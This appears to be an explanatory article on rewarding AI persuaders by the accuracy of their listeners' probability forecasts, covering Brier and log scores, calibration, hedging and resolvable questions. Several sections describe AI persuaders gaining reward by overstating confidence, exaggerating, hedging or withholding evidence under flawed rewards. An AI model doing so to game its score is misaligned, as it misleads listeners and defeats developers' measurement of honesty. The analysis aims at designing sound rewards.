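# Scoring an AI Persuader by the Accuracy of Its Listeners' Forecasts

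## What it means to score a persuader by its listeners' forecasts

Scoring a persuader by its listeners' forecasts is a way of testing or training an AI system that talks with people. The listeners state how probable they think an event is, talk with the AI, and then state a probability again. Once the outcome is known, a formula compares it with the second probability, and the result is the AI's test score or training reward. The formulas come largely from weather forecasting, where they score the person who states the chance of rain, but here they score the AI on probabilities that its listeners state.

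The persuader is the AI, or sometimes the person, whose messages are scored. The listener is the person who reads or replies to those messages and then states a probability. An AI that answers an ordinary question about next year's interest rates is a persuader even if it isn't trying to win an argument, because its answer changes what the listener believes.

The more familiar way to score a persuader is by how far it moves people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that, by this measure, AI systems now beat elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. In the same experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was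 false. If listeners do so little to filter out false claims, an AI persuader's accuracy depends heavily on what its developer rewards.

### One conversation, three rewards

Suppose a city is building a tram line to its airport, and Ana, a listener, wants to know whether the line will carry paying passengers by 30 June. She has seen headlines about both delays and progress, and she puts the chance at 50%. Her credence, the probability she assigns to a claim on a scale from 0 to 1, is therefore 0.5. This is her baseline credence because she states it before the conversation. She then talks for ten minutes with an AI that has read the contractor's reports and looked up how often lines at this stage open on time. The well-founded probability on that evidence is 0.8, meaning that about four in five projects in the same position would open on time. After the conversation, Ana states her final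 credence. On 1 July the question resolves, meaning that its answer becomes known under criteria fixed in advance.

One could reward the AI for moving a listener's credence in a chosen direction. If the direction is "yes", the reward is the final credence minus the baseline, regardless of the outcome. Given the same evidence, an AI working for the tram company does best by bringing Ana's credence to 1.0, while an AI working for the line's opponents does best by bringing it to 0. However, an experimenter can calculate this reward as soon as the conversation ends, and can use it for opinions that no later event will settle, such as whether the city should have built the line.

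Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this kind in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with an AI, and the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict the change. At each turn, the persuading AI then drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. On open-source models, this raised the shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The drop in accuracy is small, and it may be a side effect rather than a cause of the added persuasion, because one model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Still, the reward did not penalize errors, and prompting, a cruder method, reduced accuracy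 far more. Instructions to argue with facts and evidence were the most persuasive of the eight sets tested, but under them only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

A reward based on the outcome could depend only on whether Ana ended on the right side of 0.5. The AI earns 1 if she finishes above 0.5 and the tram opens, or below 0.5 and it doesn't, and otherwise earns nothing. This is much better than rewarding movement, since the AI now has a reason to steer her towards "yes" only if "yes" is the likelier answer. But it earns the same 0.8 on average whether it leaves her at 0.51 or at 1.0. She would be foolish to give up her airport parking permit at 0.51, but at 1.0 she would give it up without hesitation, and one time in five she would have no permit and no tram.

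Or the reward could depend on how good a forecast her final credence was. When the evidence supports 0.8, a credence of 0.8 should earn a higher reward than either 0.51 or 1.0. Finding a formula that does this takes some care, because nobody ever observes the 0.8, only whether there is a tram on 1 July.

### Two formulas

Write q for the final credence and x for the outcome, with x = 1 if the tram opened and x = 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared gap between them:

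Brier score = (q − x)²

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. If Ana says 0.8 and the tram opens, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, she scores 0.8² = 0.64.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened:

Log score = ln(q) if x = 1, and ln(1 − q) if x = 0

The log score has no lower limit, and its best value is 0, which a forecaster gets by giving probability 1 to what happened. With a forecast of 0.8, Ana scores −0.223 if the tram opens and −1.609 if it doesn't. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score, while Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score. Some statisticians define scores so that lower is better and others so that higher is better, so it helps to check which convention each paper uses before comparing their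 figures.

The squared gap goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who worried in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) about forecasters "playing the system". A forecaster may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather, and will then announce a forecast he doesn't believe. Brier wanted a score that would never reward this. His version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the modern figure. The log score is nearly as old. Good suggested it in *Rational Decisions* (a lecture of 1951, published in 1952 and reprinted in 1992) as a way to encourage accurate probability estimates, and connected it with information theory.

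One of Brier's examples shows the difference between accuracy and calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. About 70% of the things a calibrated person gives a 70% chance happen. Brier lists ten real forecasts for ten occasions, three of which brought rain. They score 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42, because it wouldn't have distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones. The Brier score therefore measures more than calibration. An AI that kept every listener at the long-run average would be penalized in the same way, and such hedging is a hard enough problem to need separate treatment.

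### Why persuading too hard costs something

The property Brier wanted is now called propriety. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability p gets the best expected score by stating p. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. In the standard survey, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the term to 1968 and the idea back at least to Good.

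The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Suppose the event has probability p and the stated credence is q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it fails to happen and the score is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term, p(1 − p), depends only on the event, not on q. The other term is a square, so it is never negative and equals zero only when q = p. The expected score is therefore lowest only at q = p, which makes the score strictly proper.

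The expected log score is p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so that point is the maximum and the log score is strictly proper too.

Gneiting and Raftery call the right-side reward the zero-one score and classify it as proper but not strictly proper. If someone believes the probability is 0.8, stating 0.8 maximizes their expected score, but so does stating 0.6 or 1.0.

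Applied to Ana, with the well-founded probability at 0.8, the rewards come out as follows.

| Ana's final credence | Movement towards "yes" | Expected right-side reward | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no change) | 0 | 0.5 (a tie counts half) | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.16 | −0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.1825 | −0.640 |
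| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.20 | minus infinity |

Under the movement reward, the AI should push until Ana is certain. Under the right-side reward, it has no reason to stop or continue. Under the Brier and log scores, it should bring her to 0.8 and stop. The remaining expected Brier penalty of 0.16 is the p(1 − p) term in the proof, which represents the uncertainty about the tram that the AI's evidence can't remove.

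The log score penalizes overshooting much more heavily than the Brier score does. Under the Brier score, Ana does better if she is certain than she did at 0.5 (a penalty of 0.20 against 0.25), so an AI that can only overclaim still improves its score by overclaiming in the right direction. Under the log score, she does worse past a credence of about 0.964 than if she had never had the conversation, and at 1.0 a single late tram gives the AI an infinite penalty.

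All of these are averages, and on any one question the overshooting AI will probably look better. The tram opens four times in five, and then a listener at 1.0 scores a perfect 0 while a listener at 0.8 scores 0.04. When it doesn't open, they score 1.0 and 0.64. Over a hundred such questions, with eighty openings and twenty failures, the Brier scores add up to 20 for the certain listeners and 16 for the listeners at 0.8. A tester who looks at only a handful of questions could easily pick the wrong persuader.

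### What propriety does and doesn't carry over

The theory of scoring rules assumes that whoever receives the score also chooses the probability being scored. Several methods of training language models satisfy this assumption. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for example, a model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, and a scoring rule scores that confidence. When an AI is scored on a listener's credence instead, it can affect that credence only through what it says to her, which changes what the proof guarantees.

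Suppose Ana is wary of chatbots and moves only halfway from her baseline of 0.5 to any figure the AI names. If the AI honestly says "80%", she moves to 0.65, for an expected Brier score of 0.1825. If it overstates its confidence and claims to be certain, she moves to 0.75 and the expected score improves to 0.1625. A strictly proper score rewards the AI for bringing Ana's forecast closer to 0.8, whether or not it does so honestly. Exaggeration gives Ana a better forecast here, so a good score is evidence about her credence but only weak evidence that the AI's messages were honest.

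The AI may also be wrong. If it is confident of 0.8 while only 60% of such projects open on time, then bringing Ana to 0.8 gives her an expected Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 she would have had without it. This can happen even if the AI means well. A strictly proper score gives the AI a reason to bring Ana to the probability it believes, and the outcomes, over enough questions, test whether that probability is accurate. Bad intentions and mistaken beliefs affect Ana in much the same way, so it seems right that the score should count both.

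### Judging talk by its effect on true belief

The idea of judging speakers by what their audiences come to know has a precedent in the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), he evaluates social practices, from testimony and argument to science and law, by whether they leave people with more true beliefs or fewer. He called this approach "veritistic", from the Latin for truth. In *Social Epistemology* (1999), which summarizes the book, he contrasts it with judging practices by how much agreement they produce. He grants that agreement keeps the peace, but says a consensus that the earth is flat would be no intellectual achievement. The same objection applies to the movement reward, which would give an AI a high score for producing that consensus.

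Goldman measures gains on a scale of credences. A rise in someone's degree of belief in a claim from 0.40 to 0.80 is a gain in what he calls truth-possession if the claim is true, and a loss if it is false. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson, 2011) sets out the arithmetic for groups with an example from Goldman's book. Four people hold credences of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 in a true claim. After they use some practice, their credences are 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80. The average has risen from 0.55 to 0.75, so the practice is credited with a gain of 0.20, even though the third person is now further from the truth. Judging the practice in general requires averaging again over many occasions of its use. A test of a persuader works in the same way, with an average over listeners and another over questions.

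Goldman's measure is flawed as a reward because it rises in a straight line with the listener's credence in the true answer. For Ana, the expected value of a final credence q is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. That comes to 0.68 when she is at 0.8 and 0.80 when she is certain, so the AI maximizes its expected reward by pushing her to certainty. For any yes-or-no question, Goldman's value equals 1 minus the unsquared gap between credence and outcome. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that a score built on this gap is improper, because the best report is always 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to what one believes. Squaring the gap removes this incentive to exaggerate, so the AI does best by stopping at 0.8.

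It would be unfair to hold this against Goldman, who wanted to compare practices and was not proposing to reward anyone. His main positive result, proved with Moshe Shaked, is that people can expect to gain in truth-possession if they update by Bayes' rule and correctly estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. He extends this to testimony, and admits that such estimates are hard to get right. Training an AI poses a different problem, because the AI will look for whatever listeners get wrong. The sensible course is to keep Goldman's aim and replace his linear score with a strictly proper one.

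Goldman himself acknowledged another difficulty, that judging whether a practice increases true belief requires knowing which beliefs are true, and often nobody does. He answered that it is useful to be clear about what one is looking for even when it is hard to find, just as a firm does well to write down the qualifications for a job. Olsson objected that writing the list is a waste of time if no one can tell whether any applicant meets it. His own solution relies on many practices working equally well whichever answer is true. A good meteorologist is as reliable about dry days as about wet ones, so one can rate the practice of asking her without knowing tomorrow's weather. Other practices work better for one answer than the other, such as a medical test that catches a disease more reliably than it rules it out. For these, Olsson weights the practice's performance in each case by that case's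 probability.

Forecasting questions avoid this problem more directly, because we can wait for the outcome. Nobody knows in May whether the tram will open by 30 June, but anyone can check in July. The method only works for questions of this kind. It can't settle whether the tram was worth building, nor can it settle most of the political statements in the persuasion experiments, which are about what the government ought to do.

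### From a test of misleading talk to a reward

Lukas Finnveden applied this idea to AI systems in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI might improve or damage a society's ability to work out what is true. He would like independent evaluators to publish, among other things, the results of an experiment in which people talk with an AI about a topic and are then tested to see whether they are better or worse at answering questions about related matters. If they are systematically worse, he writes, the AI may be systematically misleading.

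On the same list he includes the share of an AI's statements that are clearly true, debatable or clearly false. An AI could tell Ana about every station the builders have finished, never mention that the signalling contract is in dispute, and pass any fact-check while leaving her far too hopeful. A test of what she believes afterwards might catch this, because it measures the error in her beliefs whether a falsehood or an omission caused it, though it can't show which one did.

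Finnveden also proposes comparing an AI's ability to persuade people of true things with its ability to persuade them of anything. He calls this comparison "asymmetric persuasion" and wants the first ability to be high relative to the second. He acknowledges that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. Questions that resolve within a few months are attractive partly because they make persuasion toward the truth easier to measure. He suggests using forecasts over such periods for experiments in which one team tries to make an AI's advice as subtly misleading as it can, and the experimenters watch whether recipients notice or end up with terrible forecasts.

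His proposal does not specify how to score the answers. If people answer with probabilities, an evaluator can use the Brier score or the log score, and a developer can train a model on the same score. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, rewarding a language model with the log score of the forecasts its text led a reader to make.

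## Choosing a score that does not reward hedging

A persuader hedges when it keeps its listener's forecast near a safe middle value, or near the base rate (how often events of that kind happen), instead of passing on what it knows. An AI hedges, for example, if it has read the tram contractor's reports but tells Ana only that such projects can go either way. That statement is true, but it doesn't help her decide about her parking permit. Some scores reward hedging, and calibration is the most tempting of them to use.

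### Why calibration makes a poor reward

Band and colleagues aim for text that is "linguistically calibrated", meaning that readers can make calibrated forecasts from it. A persuader could be rewarded for meeting this goal, but people can be calibrated without being able to tell one case from another, like the forecaster in Brier's example who gives a 30% chance of rain every time. For this reason, Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

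The meteorologist Allan Murphy gave the standard account of the difference in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). He split the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate them, sort N forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Group k holds nₖ forecasts of Pₖ, and a fraction fₖ of its events happened. The base rate over all N questions is b. Then

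miscalibration = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)²

discrimination = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Statisticians call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows how these two parts combine with a third, uncertainty, to give the Brier score. Suppose we replace each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group. Miscalibration is the amount by which this correction improves the Brier score. Discrimination is the amount by which the corrected forecasts beat a forecaster who always states the base rate, and uncertainty is that forecaster's score. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty therefore equals the original Brier score.

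Suppose 50 of 100 questions have a 0.9 chance of a "yes" and the other 50 have a 0.1 chance. Suppose also that the outcomes match these chances exactly, so the answer is "yes" for 45 of the first 50 questions and 5 of the other 50. The base rate is then 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.25. The table compares five persuaders by the forecasts their listeners end up with.

| Final credence on likely / unlikely events | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score (lower is better) |
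|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.0925 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

A reward for calibration gives a higher score to a persuader who leaves everyone at 0.5 than to one who moves people to 0.95 and 0.05, because the second is slightly miscalibrated. Under the Brier score, the second does much better. The calibration reward also gives the same score to a persuader who says nothing useful and one who brings every listener to the right answer, since both have a miscalibration of 0.

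A worse problem for training is that a calibration reward would penalize an AI's first step towards being informative. Suppose an AI that has been leaving all its listeners at 0.5 begins to tell the two kinds of question apart, and they move to 0.51 on one kind and 0.49 on the other. The answer is yes for 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, so miscalibration jumps from 0 to 0.152. The Brier score improves, but only from 0.25 to 0.242.

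Discrimination would be no better as a reward on its own. The last persuader in the table gets the maximum discrimination score even though its listeners' forecasts are exactly backwards, because the formula measures only whether the groups differ.

The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can fix miscalibration afterwards but can't add discrimination. If events that listeners put at 0.95 happen 90% of the time, a researcher can read every 0.95 as 0.9. But if listeners answer 0.5 for a hundred events, the researcher can't tell from those answers which events are more likely. Foster and Hart prove that corrections for miscalibration work even as the forecasts come in, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. Such corrections help the researcher more than the listener, who acts on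 her own uncorrected number, so the persuader's score should still include miscalibration.

Calibration is useful to people making decisions. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, consider someone who always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right. For any such decision there is a matching proper score, and the calibration error under that score equals the person's regret, which is what they lost by taking the forecasts at face value. A calibrated listener can therefore safely act on her credences. But the listener who is always at 0.5 also has no regret, because this measure doesn't compare her with someone who could tell the questions apart. The same paper shows that every proper score splits into a calibration part and a part that depends on how the forecasts sort the questions, so the objection to rewarding calibration alone applies to all proper scores,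 not only to those that square the gap.

### Calibration without knowledge

In the example, a persuader needs to know the base rate to leave everyone calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a record of past outcomes can be enough, without any knowledge of the subject. They treat forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of outcomes and the forecaster picks a method. Any method that doesn't use chance will fail on some sequence, but a forecaster that randomises can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence. Adding more tests of the same type doesn't help much. Ehud Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows the list of calibration tests can pass all of them at once, even if the list is infinite.

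These results apply to long sequences in which the forecaster learns each outcome before making later forecasts. If all the questions in a test resolve on the same day, the persuader can't use the method, but it can still leave every listener forecasting a base rate, which it can often look up.

A calibration reward can also give a well-informed persuader a reason to withhold what it knows. Suppose it discusses 100 questions that are as unpredictable as coin tosses and honestly leaves its listeners at 0.5, but by chance 54 of the events happen, giving a calibration error of four percentage points. It then discusses eight questions on which it knows the answer is "no". If it leaves those listeners at 0.5 too, 54 of 108 events have happened and its calibration is perfect. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a general version of this trick, in which a forecaster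 misreports easy questions to cancel earlier sampling error. Under the Brier score, the trick adds a penalty of 0.25 on each of the eight questions, while honesty would have added none.

Measured calibration error also depends on how many distinct probabilities a forecaster uses. Suppose n questions have true chances of 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. A forecaster who states each chance correctly uses every number once, so the observed frequency for each number is either 0 or 1, and the measured calibration error is large. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) uses this case to show that a common calibration measure can favour a less informative forecaster merely for giving coarser probabilities. Anyone who uses Murphy's split to diagnose a persuader should therefore group similar credences into a few broad bins with plenty of answers in each.

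Theorists have tried to design calibration measures that reward honest forecasts. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) examines which measures do so. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that under every measure known until then, even a miscalibrated forecaster could score better than an honest one, and it introduces a measure that removes the incentive to misreport. For forecasts made in sequence, however, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that no measure can be exactly truthful and also meet two basic requirements for measuring calibration. Even a perfectly truthful measure would not solve the main problem, which is that a listener who always states the correct base rate is calibrated by definition.

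### What a proper score guarantees

If r is the persuader's own credence and q is the listener's final credence, the persuader's expected Brier score is (q − r)² + r(1 − r), by the same algebra as before. This is lowest when q = r, so if listeners report honestly, the persuader's expected reward peaks when their final credence equals its own. Whether listeners report honestly depends partly on how researchers ask and pay them. Band and colleagues describe their goal as calibration, but a constant base rate can't maximise their log-score reward unless every question really has the same chance.

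Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for hedging is the square of the difference between the persuader's credence and the listener's. If the persuader's credence is 0.9, the penalty is 0.16 for leaving Ana at 0.5 but only 0.01 for leaving her at 0.8. The score therefore strongly discourages saying nothing but does little to discourage slight hedging, which may be hard to detect in a test of a few hundred questions.

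One message usually reaches many listeners, who react differently. Their average Brier score then has a third term, the variance of their final credences:

(average q − r)² + variance of q + r(1 − r)

If the persuader's credence is 0.8 and everyone believes it when it says "about 80%", the expected score is 0.16. If it instead tells a vivid story that leaves half of them at 0.6 and half at 1.0, their average credence is still 0.8, but the expected score worsens to 0.20. A proper score therefore favours messages that different people understand in the same way. It can also favour a form of hedging that serves the listeners, which is saying less when a fuller message would spread their credences so widely that their forecasts became less accurate than before.

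A proper score also gives a persuader a reason to learn more, because better evidence allows better discrimination. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score to train a language model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search dated news articles and forecast events. They then gave the articles it found to other models, which had played no part in the training and forecast from the articles without searching. Each of these models forecast better with these articles than with those the untrained version had found, by a small margin of 0.011 to 0.016 on a Brier scale from 0 to 2.

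### Where hedging or exaggeration still pays

The guarantee covers a persuader that maximises its average score. Developers often reward something slightly different.

A pass mark is the simplest case of a score that distorts the persuader's incentives. Suppose the persuader's credence that the tram will open is 0.8, and it earns a point for every listener whose Brier score is 0.25 or better. If it leaves Ana at 0.5, she scores 0.25 whatever happens, so it is certain to get the point. If it brings her to 0.8, it gets the point only if the tram opens. A stricter pass mark of 0.01 rewards exaggeration instead. At 0.8 Ana scores 0.04 even if the tram opens, so she can't pass, but at 0.9 or above she passes four times in five. A pass mark on the average over a whole test distorts less, though a persuader that sees results along the way still has reason to hedge when it is ahead and exaggerate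 when it is behind.

Prizes for the top scorer encourage exaggeration. Imagine ten persuaders and ten independent questions, each with a 0.8 chance of "yes". Nine of the persuaders bring their listeners to 0.8, so they always tie. The tenth brings its listeners to 0.9 and beats the others whenever at most one of the ten events fails to happen, which has a probability of 38%. If it had been honest, it would have tied with the others and received a tenth of the prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) warns that winner-take-all contests encourage big risks, and quotes a contestant who looked for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, make the same complaint about Metaculus tournaments that pay only the top few. They also prove that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open,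 as the site applied it, was not proper, meaning that a forecaster with correct beliefs could sometimes expect to do better by entering a much higher probability. A developer who trains ten versions of a persuader and releases the one with the best test score is also running a contest. Even if no version is trying to win, the selection favours those that exaggerated and got lucky.

Aversion to large losses pushes the other way. A developer who fears a few disastrous answers might square each Brier score before averaging. The persuader then minimises r(1 − q)⁴ + (1 − r)q⁴, and the best q satisfies

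q/(1 − q) = ∛(r/(1 − r))

With r at 0.8, this gives 0.61, so the persuader should withhold most of what it knows. Capping the losses instead rewards the persuader for making listeners overconfident. If no listener's penalty can exceed 0.36, the expected penalty is 0.104 when Ana is at 0.8 but only 0.072 when she is certain.

Developers often cap the log score to avoid infinite penalties. Ye and colleagues analyse a version that treats the probability given to the actual outcome as at least 0.001, and show that it is no longer proper. A listener who says 0% gets a perfect score when the event doesn't happen, and when it does happen her penalty is only as large as if she had said 0.1%. Under this rule, a persuader that puts an event at 1 in 500 does best by telling people it is impossible. For yes-or-no questions, an easy fix is to clip the stated probability itself to between 0.001 and 0.999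 before scoring it. Saying 0% then counts as saying 0.1% whichever way the question resolves, so exaggeration gains nothing. However, the score can no longer distinguish between probabilities below 0.001, or between those above 0.999.

Training can distort even a correctly computed proper score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, samples several answers to a question, scores them and subtracts the group's average score. Its standard form then divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose an event has a 0.8 chance of happening and the sampled forecasts lie close to 0.8. If the event happens, forecasts of 0.78 and 0.82 differ by 0.016 in Brier score. If it doesn't, they differ by 0.064, four times as much. This larger difference allows one case where the event doesn't happen to balance four where it does. Dividing by the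 standard deviation makes each case count equally, so the more frequent cases where the event happens push the forecasts above 0.8. The training now pushes them toward about 0.94, according to a formula that Ye and colleagues derive, and the distortion grows as the forecasts rise.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports this with a log-score reward. In a simulation, standard GRPO drove forecasts to the highest or lowest possible value. When Bereket and Leskovec used it to train a small language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the model's average calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.04 or less when they used other methods or removed the division. Ye and colleagues found the same fault in news forecasting under both Brier and log rewards. In both studies, the share of correct top answers barely changed, so a developer who tracked only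 that share would have missed the problem. The arithmetic depends only on the scores, so it should also apply to a group of messages that a developer scores by listeners' credences.

### Brier or log

The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, so the choice between them depends on which errors should be penalized most. The Brier score depends on the absolute difference between probabilities. It adds an average penalty of 0.0081 for saying 10% when the chance is 1%, and the same for saying 59% when the chance is 50%. The log score is more sensitive to ratios, so its average penalty is 0.071 for the first error and 0.016 for the second. This sensitivity is valuable when people use the persuader to think about rare disasters. Under the Brier score, saying 0% when the chance is 1% adds an average penalty of only 0.0001, which gives a persuader almost no reason to mention the risk.

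Under the log score, a listener who is nearly sure may well say 100%, and if she is wrong once in ten thousand answers, the persuader's average score is minus infinity. This would train the persuader to keep listeners away from the ends of the scale. Suppose the well-founded probability is 0.97 and some listeners who reach it round up to 100%. With the unclipped log score, the persuader does better by holding everyone at 0.9, where nobody rounds up, even if very few would do so at 0.97. If probabilities are clipped at 0.001 and 0.999, holding listeners at 0.9 improves the score only if at least about half would otherwise round up. Under the Brier score it never does, since rounding 0.97 up to 1 adds 0.0009 to the expected penalty, while stopping at 0.9 adds 0.0049.

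The log score can bring back the hedging that a proper score should prevent, because people sometimes give forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. A model that stands in for listeners during training can avoid those forecasts, so the log score is easier to use there.

### Five proper scores in one training experiment

In theory, all strictly proper scores have the same best forecast. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether they also produce the same forecaster after limited training. They trained five versions of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each rewarded with a different score, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. Each version received only information from before a cut-off date. The five scores were the Brier score, the log score, the spherical score and two from the "beta"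 family. The spherical score divides p, the probability given to the actual outcome, by the length of the forecast vector, √(p² + (1 − p)²). The beta family lets the designer choose where errors matter most. Beta(2,8) stresses low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) stresses those near 0.5.

Everything else stayed fixed, including the 200 training steps and the eight sampled answers per question. The researchers used a variant of GRPO that omits division by the standard deviation, and they clipped probabilities to the range 0.001 to 0.999. They then tested each version on 965 new questions, with five forecasts per question.

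In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten groups. Ranking is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't. The last row, which wasn't part of the experiment, gives the scores of a forecaster who always states the test set's base rate of 28.5%.

| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Ranking |
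|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
| Always 28.5% | 0.2038 | −0.598 | 0 | 0.5 |

On these real questions, as in the worked example, the constant forecaster beats every model on calibration but does worse than all of them on every other measure. All five rewards significantly improved the Brier score. Beta(8,8) helped least. Although it is strictly proper, it gives little weight to low probabilities, and fewer than three in ten of these events happened, so it may have given a weak signal on most of the questions.

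The difference between the Brier and log rewards is too small to show which is better. When the researchers repeated those two conditions with three random seeds each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average even on the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and ranking ability was identical. The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the difference between the two rewards. There was a steadier contrast in a statistical model of the errors, where the Brier-trained models drew more relevant information into their forecasts and the log-trained ones had less bias and less random variation. In Ye and colleagues' single runs without the division, the Brier reward instead gave better overall accuracy, on both the Brier score (0.673 against 0.687) and the log score (−1.515 against −1.542).

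Both experiments scored the model's own forecasts rather than a listener's. They therefore did not test cases where a person misreads a message or rounds 97% up to 100%, which is where the two scores differ most. Since accuracy gives no clear reason to prefer either score, the choice should depend on how human listeners behave, and this favours the Brier score as the default reward. A developer who cares about rare events can also calculate a log score on clipped probabilities and check whether listeners still distinguish between 1% and 0%.

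## Writing questions that will resolve

A tester can score a credence only once the outcome is known, so the scheme needs questions whose answers will become known in a form that people on both sides of an argument would accept. Most of the claims people argue over need to be rewritten to meet these requirements.

### What a question must specify

Ana's question was whether the tram would carry paying passengers by 30 June. That sounds precise, but suppose the operator sells tickets on 28 June for a ceremonial ride along half the line. A tester who decides in July whether this counts may also be deciding which persuader gets the better score. A complete question settles four things in advance:

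- **Event:** a scheduled tram carries at least one fare-paying passenger to the airport station.
- **Period:** from 00:00 on 1 May 2027 to 23:59 on 30 June 2027, local time.
- **Source:** the city transport authority's service announcements or, if there are none, reports in two named newspapers.
- **Ambiguous cases:** ceremonial and free rides don't count. If the sources conflict, a named arbiter decides by 14 July. If the arbiter can't tell, the tester annuls the question and nobody receives a score.

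Vague terms cause trouble even when both sides mean well. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly sells" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and the bettors needed an arbiter. Sometimes a narrower event can replace a hard-to-define term. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) suggest replacing "war" between China and Taiwan with more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours, because "missile" is much easier to define. They also warn against relying on sources that may never exist, such as a consultancy's one-off estimate of global investment in AI.

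*Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* contrasts two ways to handle ambiguity: writing detailed rules in advance, or stating general principles and deciding details as they come up. Detailed rules are safer when the result is a training reward, because they leave the developer less room to interpret an awkward outcome favourably. But no list of rules covers everything, so the arbiter is still necessary.

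The listener should see the same criteria as the persuader. If Ana thinks a ceremonial ride counts, she may say 0.9 after hearing an honest "about 80%", and the persuader's score will drop because she misread the question.

### Rewriting an argument

Suppose a country will raise its minimum wage by 15% on 1 April 2027, and a critic says that the policy will hurt the economy. Unemployment is 4.6%. A tester could replace the critic's claim with three questions, each resolved by the first figures that the national statistics office publishes before 30 June 2028:

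1. Will the unemployment rate for October to December 2027 be 5.0% or higher?
2. Will real GDP in the last quarter of 2027 be less than 1.0% above its level a year earlier?
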